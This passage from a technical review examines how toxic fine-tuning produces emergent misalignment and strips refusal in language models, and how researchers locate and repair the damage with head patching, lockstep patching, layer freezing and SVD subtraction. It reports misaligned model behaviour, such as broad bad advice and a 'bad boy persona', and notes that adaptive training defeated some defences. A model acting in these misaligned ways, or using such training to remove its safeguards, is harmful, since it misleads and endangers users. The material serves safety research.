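On average, heads from the finance and sports models replaced each other almost perfectly, while the medical model's heads had a weaker effect in the other two. Recoveries on single prompts varied widely, from 0.02 to 2.73. On one prompt, the original model's heads made all three corrupted models favour the misaligned answer more. The corrupted heads were reducing the preference for that answer, and a donor could still get a positive recovery by reproducing the reduction.

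These final tests all used the same nine prompts. The medical model wrote both fixed answers for every prompt, so the preference scores may suit that model's style better than the others'. Tests that measure free answers avoid this problem, but the researchers still used the fixed answers to choose which heads to test. The study used one base model and one training run per dataset, so it can't show whether another run would lead to the same heads.

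LoRA changed attention and MLP weights throughout the network, so the three heads may also be relaying a change made in earlier layers. Weight patching, described above, could test this.

### Strengthening a persona or learning from the data

If three kinds of bad advice act through the same heads, those heads may already have had a related function before fine-tuning. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that just three attention heads could control persona and style in models without any harmful fine-tuning. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, by Guanzheng Qin and colleagues, gives a rough account of role-play in which models gather clues about a character, combine them into a stable intention, and then turn that intention into words. Haseeb and Tahir took their method of tracing heads against a direction from this work. But this work concerns ordinary role-play,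 and neither study shows that the same heads cause emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue that fine-tuning strengthens a persona learned in pretraining. A model trained on many villains' speeches can represent a villain, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this representation because villains give bad advice. This makes the villain's other habits more likely too. Their best evidence is that adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o is enough to make it misaligned, so the later layers must already be able to turn that feature into harmful text.

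Reinforcement learning provides some further support. It scores a model's answers instead of giving it harmful text to imitate, so the model gets much less information about how to misbehave. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers still produced broad misalignment, and a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

Some of the relevant structure exists before a model becomes an assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a direction in activation space that affects how readily a model leaves its usual assistant role, looks very similar in pretrained models and their post-trained versions. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gave an unmodified base model the fine-tuned model's internal record of a prompt. This was enough to produce the fine-tuned behaviour for the dispositions it studied, but new capabilities mostly needed the fine-tuned weights during the answer as well.

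Li and colleagues found that the corrupted model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, and so they dispute the idea that the model simply becomes evil. They measured each test prompt's distance from the training data by running the original model on it and taking 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the average activation on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers.

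The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well one can predict a single answer. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and at the layer that gave the best result. But the correlation appeared across many layers, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also used activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. For example, models trained to be bad tutors were bad tutors in many subjects, but misbehaved less when the task changed.

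Li and colleagues then compared the corrupted models with original models that a system prompt had told to be evil. If emergent misalignment were a general change of persona, the two should behave alike. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 for the corrupted models and only −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the prompted models varied widely, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo. In Olmo, fine-tuning produced nearly the same correlation (−0.65) as the evil prompt, so the comparison doesn't distinguish fine-tuning from prompting in every model.

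These results count against a persona that is equally active on all prompts, but not against a persona feature that fine-tuning activates more strongly on some prompts than on others. Such a feature could exist before training and still respond most to prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, one could measure the toxic persona's activation on each prompt and check whether it falls with distance from the training data as harm does. If it does, the two accounts describe the same change. If the feature is equally active on near and distant prompts, something else must determine when the model misbehaves.

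Neither account fully explains how the choice of fine-tuning data affects misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found villains, domination and cynical humour. Fine-tuning on these documents produced almost no coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs written by a language model from the same material produced up to 10.8%. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect, so both content and form contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training on question-and-answer pairs attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, while training on a story about a villain does not.

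*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, and finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. One apparent effect in its experiments, a very quick return to good behaviour, came largely from differences in answer length. Such differences could also make a feature or head look responsible for the misalignment. The clean fine-tune used for comparison should therefore match the harmful one in format and answer length as well as in subject.

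## Testing whether the corruption is concentrated

Researchers often call the damage from toxic fine-tuning localised, but they rarely say how localised it is. To support the claim, they need to report both the share of the model's components they picked out and the share of the effect those components account for. Neither number means much alone, since half of a model's heads will probably account for a large part of almost any behaviour. Researchers also need controls, because the way they choose or measure a small set of heads can by itself make the set look important.

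### The share of heads and the share of the effect

Haseeb and Tahir report enough to calculate both numbers for their three models with emergent misalignment. They inserted the outputs of a corrupted model's top five heads into the original model, all at once, and measured how far the state at layer 23 turned towards the misalignment direction. They had ranked 368 heads, so five heads are 1.4% of the candidates. The share of the effect is the turn that these heads cause, divided by the full difference between the two models:

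$$\text{share} = \frac{\cos_{\text{patched}} - \cos_{\text{original}}}{\cos_{\text{corrupted}} - \cos_{\text{original}}}$$

| Corrupted model | Full difference | Five heads | Share | Random five heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.0761 | 0.0164 | 22% | 0.0029 | 4% |
| Finance | 0.0867 | 0.0420 | 48% | 0.0047 | 5% |
| Extreme sports | 0.0731 | 0.0380 | 52% | 0.0022 | 3% |

1.4% of the heads account for between a fifth and a half of the turn. The effect is clearly concentrated among the heads, but the 368 candidates exclude the heads of layer 23 and all MLP layers, which LoRA also changed, so inserting all 368 heads might not reproduce the full difference.

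The remaining 78% in the medical model does not necessarily come from other components, because components affect one another and their shares need not add up to 100%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of their separate effects. Components that back each other up instead have a joint effect smaller than the sum.

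A high cosine score doesn't prove that a head writes anything related to misalignment, because a head can also raise the cosine by cancelling other parts of the state. Suppose the part of the original state that lies along the misalignment direction has length 1 and the rest has length 10, which gives a cosine of 0.10. A head that adds 1 along the direction raises the cosine to 0.20, and so does a head that adds nothing along the direction but cancels half of the rest. The scores also aren't additive, since the two heads together raise the cosine to 0.37, a gain of 0.27, while their separate gains sum to only 0.19.

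The share also depends on the measure. When Haseeb and Tahir restored the same five heads in the corrupted models, misaligned answers fell by 41% in the medical model, 75% in the finance model and 73% in the sports model, all higher than the cosine shares. A claim such as "five heads carry half the damage" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the direction of patching.

### Random heads and a harmless fine-tune

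The first control is to patch the same number of random components of the same type from the same layers. Without it, we might credit particular heads with an effect that any disturbance of those layers would have. This is a real risk, since Lin and colleagues found that flattening the attention of any one of several heads in a sensitive layer cut a backdoor's success by about 40%.

Haseeb and Tahir drew ten random sets of heads for each corrupted model, and restoring the selected heads left fewer misaligned answers than restoring any of the ten. If the selected heads were no better than random ones, this would still happen about once in 11 tries for each model, so more random sets would make the test stronger. Choosing random heads whose outputs had changed about as much as those of the selected heads would also help, because undoing a large change may disturb the model more than undoing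 a small one.

The second control, a harmless fine-tune, helps identify changes that any training on similar text would cause. Haseeb and Tahir restored the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and its average preference for the misaligned answers barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. In the harmful medical model, setting those heads' outputs to zero lowered the preference by 0.066 on the same ten prompts. The two interventions differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that the heads promote misaligned answers only after harmful training. However, Haseeb and Tahir did not rank the harmless model's own heads.

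### Another task's circuit

A set of heads can pass both controls and still have little to do with the behaviour. Some components matter for nearly everything a model does, so removing them damages any task far more than removing random components would. To control for this, researchers can remove the circuit of an unrelated task and compare the damage.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran this comparison on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 examples, using both attribution with integrated gradients and relevance patching, a related method with a modified backward pass. They kept the top 10% of components for each example and defined the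 task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

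If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani repeated everything with single MLP neurons instead of heads and whole MLP layers.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Reuse across examples | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
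| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, and the table gives the median. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of components, as a share of its original accuracy. The random set has the same size and mix of component types as the circuit.

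Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but shared few neurons across examples. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps between ablating a task's own circuit and another's of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP layers, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. Li and Subramani also tested circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

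There were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects didn't lower accuracy on that task, so the circuit was neither specific nor necessary. Addition was the only task with clearly specific components. When the researchers ablated only the components in the addition circuit that weren't also in the other task's circuit, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

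The larger units had low specificity partly because the circuits contained so many MLP layers. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients put an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers among the top 10% of components, depending on the task. Removing that many would ruin performance on almost any task. Relevance patching selected fewer MLP layers, but its circuits were only slightly more necessary than random sets, which left little room for a large gap. Neither result shows that a set of five attention heads must be equally unspecific. None of the tasks involved toxic fine-tuning, so the study is better evidence that researchers need this control than that claims about corruption would fail it.

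The control for a corrupted model has two parts. Researchers restore the components of an unrelated circuit and check that the corruption remains. Separately, they restore the suspected components and check that the model keeps everything else it learned from fine-tuning, such as a new format or new medical facts.

### New data, new training runs and both directions

Choosing the five highest of 368 noisy scores tends to select heads that scored well by chance on the prompts used for ranking. Even if no head had any effect, five would still rank highest, and their apparent effect would disappear on new prompts. Researchers should therefore choose components on one set of data and test them on another.

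Haseeb and Tahir used 50 prompts for ranking, 10 for checks and 9 for the final tests. However, they chose layer 23 for its large difference on the same ten prompts used to calculate the full differences in the table above. This overlap may make those differences a little too large and the shares too small, but it doesn't affect the restoration results, which come from the nine test prompts.

Holding back data doesn't guarantee that another sample would lead to the same circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that attribution with integrated gradients finds significantly different circuits on new examples from the same distribution. In the paper's experiments, a newer method called CEAP was at least as stable as integrated gradients and about equally faithful. Different sentence templates also activated distinct circuits, so a circuit averaged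 over many templates may not describe any single template's circuit well.

Haseeb and Tahir trained only one model per dataset, all with the same random seed. Another run, with the training examples in a different order, might corrupt a different set of heads with the same effect. Testing the same models on new data can't show whether the corrupted heads are particular to one run, because every prompt tests the same weights.

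The last control is to patch in both directions, because patching single heads in only one direction can miss both members of a pair. In the earlier example of the invented heads P and Q, restoring one head at a time finds them when the behaviour needs both, and inserting one head at a time finds them when either is enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates.

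Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads by inserting them one at a time, so they could have missed heads that work only in combination. They then tested the top five together by restoration. They measured the effect of insertion by cosine similarity and the effect of restoration by the model's answers, so their results don't show whether inserting the five heads would make the original model give misaligned answers.

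### Results that depend on the measurement

Even with these controls, two reasonable measures can pick out different heads. Zhang and Nanda showed this for the indirect-object circuit, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but missed one of them, head 11.10, when they measured the probability of the right name. That probability was only 0.03 in the contrast run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection.

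This problem is worse in a badly corrupted model. After training on "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the average logit difference was −11.06. At that difference, the right name has a probability of at most 0.00002. If restoring one head raised the difference to −5, it would undo about 41% of the fall from 3.55, but the probability would still be below 0.01, so the head would look unimportant when judged by probability.

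Results also depend on how researchers make the contrast run. Some swap key words for similar ones, while others add random (Gaussian) noise to the words' embeddings. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the early-middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They did not conclude that the noise results were inflated. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

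The researchers did find signs that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. On ordinary indirect-object sentences, the name movers give an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half of the logit difference after noise, but all of it after word swaps. With noise, head 0.10 also appeared harmful to the task on some measures, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name.

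Kulumba and colleagues compared noise with common English words when tracing their French trigger. Restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words, although they describe noise as inflating the estimates for early layers. The noise had damaged the trigger's positions so badly that later heads could no longer combine its words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. Noise can evidently hide an early effect as well as exaggerate one, so a peak or gap in the early layers needs checking with real words.

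Cross-model patching avoids noise because both models process the same sentence. However, it inserts one component's output among another model's activations, and this mismatch can itself have effects. When Kulumba and colleagues patched single MLP layers within one model, most of the middle layers had effects of −5% to −20%, which they attribute to the mismatch rather than to real suppression of French.

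Automated searches are at least as sensitive to their settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested integrated gradients attribution on the greater-than task in a Llama chat model. Changing both the kind of patch and how the method combined scores across examples gave a Jaccard overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit used for comparison. Li and Subramani similarly found that their two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two researchers could therefore easily name different components in the same corrupted model without either making an error.

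### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because later components compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, the part of the logit that the head itself writes:

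$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. An investigator who relied on ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes a model predicted the right token better without the head. Part of the cause is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the researchers treat that figure as a rough guide. Some MLP neurons also contribute,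 because they normally cancel part of what the head writes and stop doing so when the head is removed.

Circuit searches are still partly reliable even if ablation understates components' effects. A few components matter much more than the rest, so they usually still rank highest. Components near the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded.

Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are more vulnerable to self-repair, because training can change how much of it occurs, as it did for name mover 9.9. A head could contribute more than before and still seem to matter less when ablated. Chhabra and colleagues also relied on ablation when they concluded that toxic fine-tuning had suppressed the S-inhibition heads, since ablating them had little effect in the corrupted model. Self-repair could have hidden part of the effect, but not through one S-inhibition head compensating for another, because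 they ablated the whole group at once. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most, or keeping the normalisation fixed during the test.

### Changed outputs and changed weights

Even if restoring a head's original output removes the corruption in every test, fine-tuning may have changed the head's input and not its weights. If $f(W, x)$ is the output of a head with weights $W$ and input $x$, the total change has three parts:

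$$\begin{aligned}
f(W', x') - f(W, x) ={} & \underbrace{f(W', x) - f(W, x)}_{\text{new weights only}} + \underbrace{f(W, x') - f(W, x)}_{\text{new input only}} \\
& + \text{interaction}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a head only multiplies its input by its weight. If fine-tuning raises the weight from 2 to 3 and earlier layers raise the input from 1 to 4, the output rises from 2 to 12. The new weight alone would add 1, the new input alone would add 6, and the other 3 appear only when both change. Cross-model patching transfers the full increase of 10, so the whole increase is attributed to this head, although most of it came from earlier layers.

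A head's output can change because its weights changed or because its input changed. When both models are available, these two effects are easy to measure by running each head on the other model's input and comparing the outputs. This shows how much of the change in the head's output came from its own weights. To measure the effect on the model's behaviour, one can swap only the weights, as Sun and colleagues did. They argue that activation patching and weight swapping may well identify different components without contradicting each other.

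Neither the indirect-object study nor Haseeb and Tahir's study separates the two kinds of change, though Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches include upstream differences.

### Applying the checks to two claims

| Check | Chhabra and colleagues, indirect objects | Haseeb and Tahir, emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both shares stated | No joint share of the effect | Yes, can be calculated |
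| Random heads from the same layers | None reported | Passes, narrowly for the medical model |
| Harmless fine-tune | Passes | Partly, only for heads already chosen |
| Another task's circuit | None reported | None reported |
| Separate data for choosing and testing | Fails, circuits tested on the fine-tuning data | Mostly passes |
| Several training runs | None reported | Fails, one run per dataset |
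| Both directions of patching | Fails, corrupted into original only | Partly, with different measures |
| Weights separated from upstream changes | No | No |

The indirect-object study fully passes only one check, but an important one, the comparison with a clean fine-tune. The clean fine-tune used the same kind of sentences and the same settings, so the wrong names very likely caused the reversal in the name movers. The study therefore supports the claim that toxic fine-tuning changed what the circuit's heads do, but not the stronger claim that the damage is confined to them.

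Haseeb and Tahir have better evidence of concentration. In the finance and sports models, five heads affected the answers far more than other heads in the same layers did, on prompts that weren't used to choose them. In the medical model, the advantage over random heads was much smaller. The study most needs repeated training runs on the same data. If those runs led to the same heads, the result would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of training.

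### A checklist for claims of localised damage

1. What share of which components accounts for what share of which effect?
2. Do random components from the same layers have a much smaller effect?
3. Does a harmless fine-tune in the same format leave these components unchanged?
4. Does restoring an unrelated circuit leave the corruption in place?
5. Did the researchers test the components on new data, and in more than one training run?
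6. Do insertion and restoration agree when the measure is the same?
7. Does the result survive a different measure and a different kind of ablation?
8. Did the components' own weights change, or only their inputs?

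## Repairing the model and finding where the damage can be undone

Knowing which components carry the damage should make a corrupted model easier to repair. But a successful repair doesn't show where the damage was, because training can restore a behaviour through components that the corruption didn't change. The simplest repair is to train the corrupted model further on correct examples, which doesn't require locating the damage.

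### Retraining on clean data

Chhabra and colleagues took the two versions of GPT-2 small that they had taught to give wrong final names and retrained them on the correct sentences. They retrained each model for as many epochs as they had corrupted it, three for the one taught random names and five for the one taught the subject's name. Both models recovered. Name mover head 9.9 copied the right name again, more strongly than in the original model. When the researchers searched for the circuits again, they found ones much like the original, with some extra heads.

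The new circuits had a faithfulness of 95% and 96%. These figures compare each circuit with the retrained model it came from, so they don't measure how much performance the models regained. An entirely new circuit could also score just as high. The same heads had the same functions as before, which is the evidence that the old mechanism returned.

Performance on the greater-than task also recovered. After three epochs of retraining, the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones was 94%, up from −97% in the corrupted model. Head 9.1 had dropped out of the circuit but rejoined it, and the MLP in layer 9 promoted later years again. Clean fine-tuning of GPT-2 small had raised the same measure from about 84% to 95%. On both tasks, retraining produced a model closer to a clean fine-tune than to the original.

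Emergent misalignment can be even easier to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, due to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

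By the end, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health data seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the training that caused it. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can hide misalignment from general tests without removing it, so even a score near zero may overstate the recovery.

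### Did the old mechanism survive?

A model's quick recovery doesn't prove that the old mechanism survived, because models can also recover quickly after losing the components themselves. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small models that pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

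In DistilBERT, one of these models, the removal cut F1, a score out of 1 that combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to 0.03. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.92. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of them had already responded to related words. One neuron that had responded strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

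A behaviour can therefore return within two epochs through different neurons. The remaining half of the network may still have held some of the ability, so the model may not have relearned it from nothing. It is also uncertain how well the ranking identified the neurons that mattered. In DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked half lowered F1 only from 0.43 to 0.39, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22.

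Toxic fine-tuning deletes nothing, which makes it more plausible that the original circuit survives, but the recovery of GPT-2 small doesn't establish this. Retraining took as many epochs as the corruption had, and the same clean data had tripled the original model's logit difference in three epochs. Training at that pace could perhaps also have rebuilt a damaged circuit. The GPT-4o result is better evidence of survival, since training on 140 examples largely reversed the effect of training on 6,000.

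The most direct tests avoid retraining, which could rebuild what the damage removed. In GPT-2 small, one could pass names through the output-value matrices of the corrupted name movers, as researchers did for the original heads. If the same names still rank highest in the output, the heads can still copy and only their attention has changed. Restoring the original outputs of the S-inhibition heads would then show whether copying resumes. In a test of this kind, Jain and colleagues pruned a few neurons and restored a counting ability that the network seemed to have lost.

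A test that uses retraining needs a control that shows how fast the model would learn without the old mechanism. One could reset the circuit's heads to random weights in a copy of GPT-2 small and train the copy on the same clean sentences. If the corrupted model recovers much faster than this copy, it probably kept something useful in those heads.

Deeb and Roger have a neater test for facts, designed for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They give an attacker some of the removed facts, and the attacker uses these to try to recover others that can't be guessed from them. If the other facts return, they must still have been in the weights. The test doesn't carry over directly to indirect objects, because a model that learned the rule from scratch on some names would probably apply it to the rest.

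### Lockstep patching and the transition depth

Researchers have tested, without retraining the model, whether its ability to refuse survives harmful fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models from four families on between 5 and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The original models refused at least 91% of harmful test prompts. After training on 100 examples, none refused more than 6%. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and opened with an explicit phrase such as "I cannot".

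Frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the corrupted models, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995. This is limited evidence that safety training survived, because most of the separation comes from pretraining. Probes fitted to base models that had never had safety training reached 0.91 to 0.94, nearly as high as probes fitted to the chat models built on them. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached about 0.84.

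Lee and colleagues used lockstep patching to find where refusal could be restored. They ran the original and corrupted models side by side on the same tokens and, at one chosen layer, replaced the corrupted model's whole residual stream with the original model's. They did this at every token of the prompt and then at each new token of the answer, feeding both models the token the patched model had just produced. If they had patched only the prompt, the corrupted layers could still have changed the answer after it began.

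A patch at layer $\ell$ cancels the effect of all changes in the layers up to $\ell$, and leaves the later layers corrupted. Let $R(\ell)$ be the refusal rate with the patch at layer $\ell$, and $R(L)$ the rate with the patch at the last layer. The transition depth $\ell^*$ is the shallowest measured layer at which refusal reaches half of that final rate:

$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,R(L)\right\}$$

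In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from zero, refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. The refusal rate was at most 5% with the patch at layer 12, but 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. With the original state patched in at layer 15, the model refused almost normally even though the 16 later layers kept their altered weights. The later part of the refusal mechanism had therefore survived, and the changes in layers 13 to 15 caused most of the loss of refusal.

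Lee and colleagues checked that the restored refusals depended on what the inserted state contained. When they inserted the original model's state from a harmless prompt, the refusal rate never rose above 10%. A state from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals in the middle layers and nearly all by layer 27.

The transition was about halfway through the network in four of the six models, and 65% and 81% of the way through in the other two. These depths are approximate because the researchers patched only every third to fifth layer. The transition tended to be deeper after training on more harmful examples.

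### Freezing layers and moving the damage

Freezing the layers up to the transition during training did not prevent the damage, as it should have if those layers carried it. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. They chose layer 17 because it was the average transition depth in a separate set of runs. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%. In the other five models, each frozen up to its own transition depth, refusal fell to 4% or less.

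The researchers then used lockstep patching on versions of Llama trained with different numbers of frozen layers. The table gives the transition depth in three training runs.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or above in all three |

Part of this movement is unavoidable, because frozen layers are identical in the two models. A patch there changes nothing, so the transition has to lie above them. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, it could have moved only as far as layer 18, and it moved to 27 or 28. In the model trained without freezing, changes in the upper layers hardly affected refusal once the original state was restored at layer 15. With freezing, those layers changed enough to remove refusal by themselves, so training had produced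 the same behaviour in a different way.

Patching in the other direction gave consistent results. When Lee and colleagues inserted states from the partly frozen model into the original at layer 28 or above, the refusal rate fell to zero. States from a harmless fine-tune left it at 70% to 85%. The other five models also showed relocation, but over shorter distances, with transitions two to nine layers above the frozen layers.

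SPPFT, an earlier defence, freezes a band of middle layers that its developers had identified as important for safety. Lee and colleagues tested it on four models using the published bands, and refusal still fell to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well. In their own six models, training only the first four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less, and training only the last four did the same in five of the six. No single region of the network seems necessary for the damage.

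Counting explicit refusals understates how much freezing helped in some models. Across the six models, 30% of answers after freezing contained no recognised refusal but were safe according to Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these answers restated the request and then called it illegal or unethical. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share stayed near 90%, so freezing failed there by either measure.

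Freezing layers did protect Llama against small amounts of harmful data. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, it refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts if layers 0 to 17 were frozen, and at most 5% if no layers were. When the same number of layers was frozen at the top of the network instead, it refused only 16% to 24%. The protection from freezing layers 0 to 17 held at ten examples but had failed by 25.

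Freezing also helped when harmful examples were mixed into ordinary training data. With five harmful examples in a hundred, the frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts and learned its ordinary task. With fifteen, it refused only 8% to 14%. A developer could therefore use freezing to protect against accidental contamination. The results also suggest that training removes refusal most easily in the lower layers, but can remove it in other layers given enough harmful examples.

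Research on editing facts had already found a similar problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the layer where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact with the layer where editing that fact works best. Lee and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the two are not the same. Similarly, lockstep patching showed where refusal could be restored in a finished model, but not which layers to protect during training.

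### Removing the largest directions of the update

Someone who has both the original and the corrupted weights can also try to remove part of the change itself. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes along one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The LoRA updates in this study had at most 16 pieces per matrix. Lee and colleagues subtracted the two largest pieces from every matrix that training had changed.

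Subtracting the two largest pieces worked well after short fine-tunes that changed only the attention weights. In four models, refusal returned to between 76% and 100%, and the repaired models didn't become more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Subtracting two random pieces never brought refusal above 26%. But the random pieces weren't matched to the largest two in size, so the difference may be due to size rather than direction.

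Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. The next table comes from Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on both attention and MLP weights.

| Epochs of harmful training | Average size of the change | Share of squared size in the top two pieces | Refusal after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.323 | 55% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60% | 41% |
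| 8 | 0.697 | 61% | 34% |

The part of the change left after the repair grew because the change as a whole more than tripled in size, even though the top two pieces made up a growing share of it. A rough calculation from these averages puts the size of the remaining part at 0.14 after one epoch and 0.44 after eight. This growth may explain some of the decline.

Removing more pieces can help. When 5% to 35% of the training examples were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task, subtracting the top four pieces restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine fine-tunes of Llama. How much this harms performance on the ordinary task depends on the measure. When the researchers removed only as many pieces as each repair required, the models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched the references.

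Failed repairs are also hard to predict. Lee and colleagues built a detector based on how evenly the update was spread over its pieces, but it flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Most of the failures it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning. In their tests, training designed to get round these defences defeated both freezing and the removal of the top two pieces.

Repairing the activations with a single direction was no more reliable. In OLMo-2-13B, restoring only the main direction of difference between the original and corrupted states worked nearly as well as restoring the full state, but in Llama-3.1-8B it achieved at most 39% of the full effect. In a Qwen model, adding the original refusal direction back into the residual stream raised refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

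### Training a repair on selected layers

A method from October 2026 adds a trained repair to the corrupted model instead of subtracting the damage. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, first measured how each layer of the original model affects refusal. They scaled the layer's weights up or down by a fraction $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2. They then counted refusals, $c_\ell^{+}$ with the stronger layer and $c_\ell^{-}$ with the weaker one, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill time". The sensitivity of layer $\ell$ is

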